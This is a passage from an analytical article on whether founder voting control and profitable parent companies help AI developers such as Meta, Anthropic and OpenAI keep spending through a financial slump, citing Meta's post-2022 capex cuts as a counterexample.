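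An incumbent also has to be willing to spend its profits in a slump, which depends partly on who controls it. Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's. Newer developers have similar protection from outside investors. A single share held by Anthropic's founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. OpenAI's board answers to a nonprofit foundation.

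Shareholders can therefore rarely outvote the people who run these companies, but they can refuse to buy new shares. Founder control protects spending best at a company that has already raised its money, such as Anthropic, and would protect it much less at OpenAI or SpaceX in a financing shock. Microsoft and Amazon have no founder with a majority of votes, so their shareholders could press harder for cuts that would also affect OpenAI and Anthropic.

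Meta's recovery after 2022 only partly supports the claim about incumbents. Meta cut its capex in 2023, raised it again the next year and kept its advertising business strong, but it didn't release what it called its first frontier model until 2026. During the same slump, Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Amazon and Google made large investments in Anthropic later that year. Those start-ups took the lead with incumbents' money. Meta is only one company, and its AI lab may have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to its budget, but its experience is a good reason to doubt that a developer with a profitable parent will come out of the next downturn ahead.
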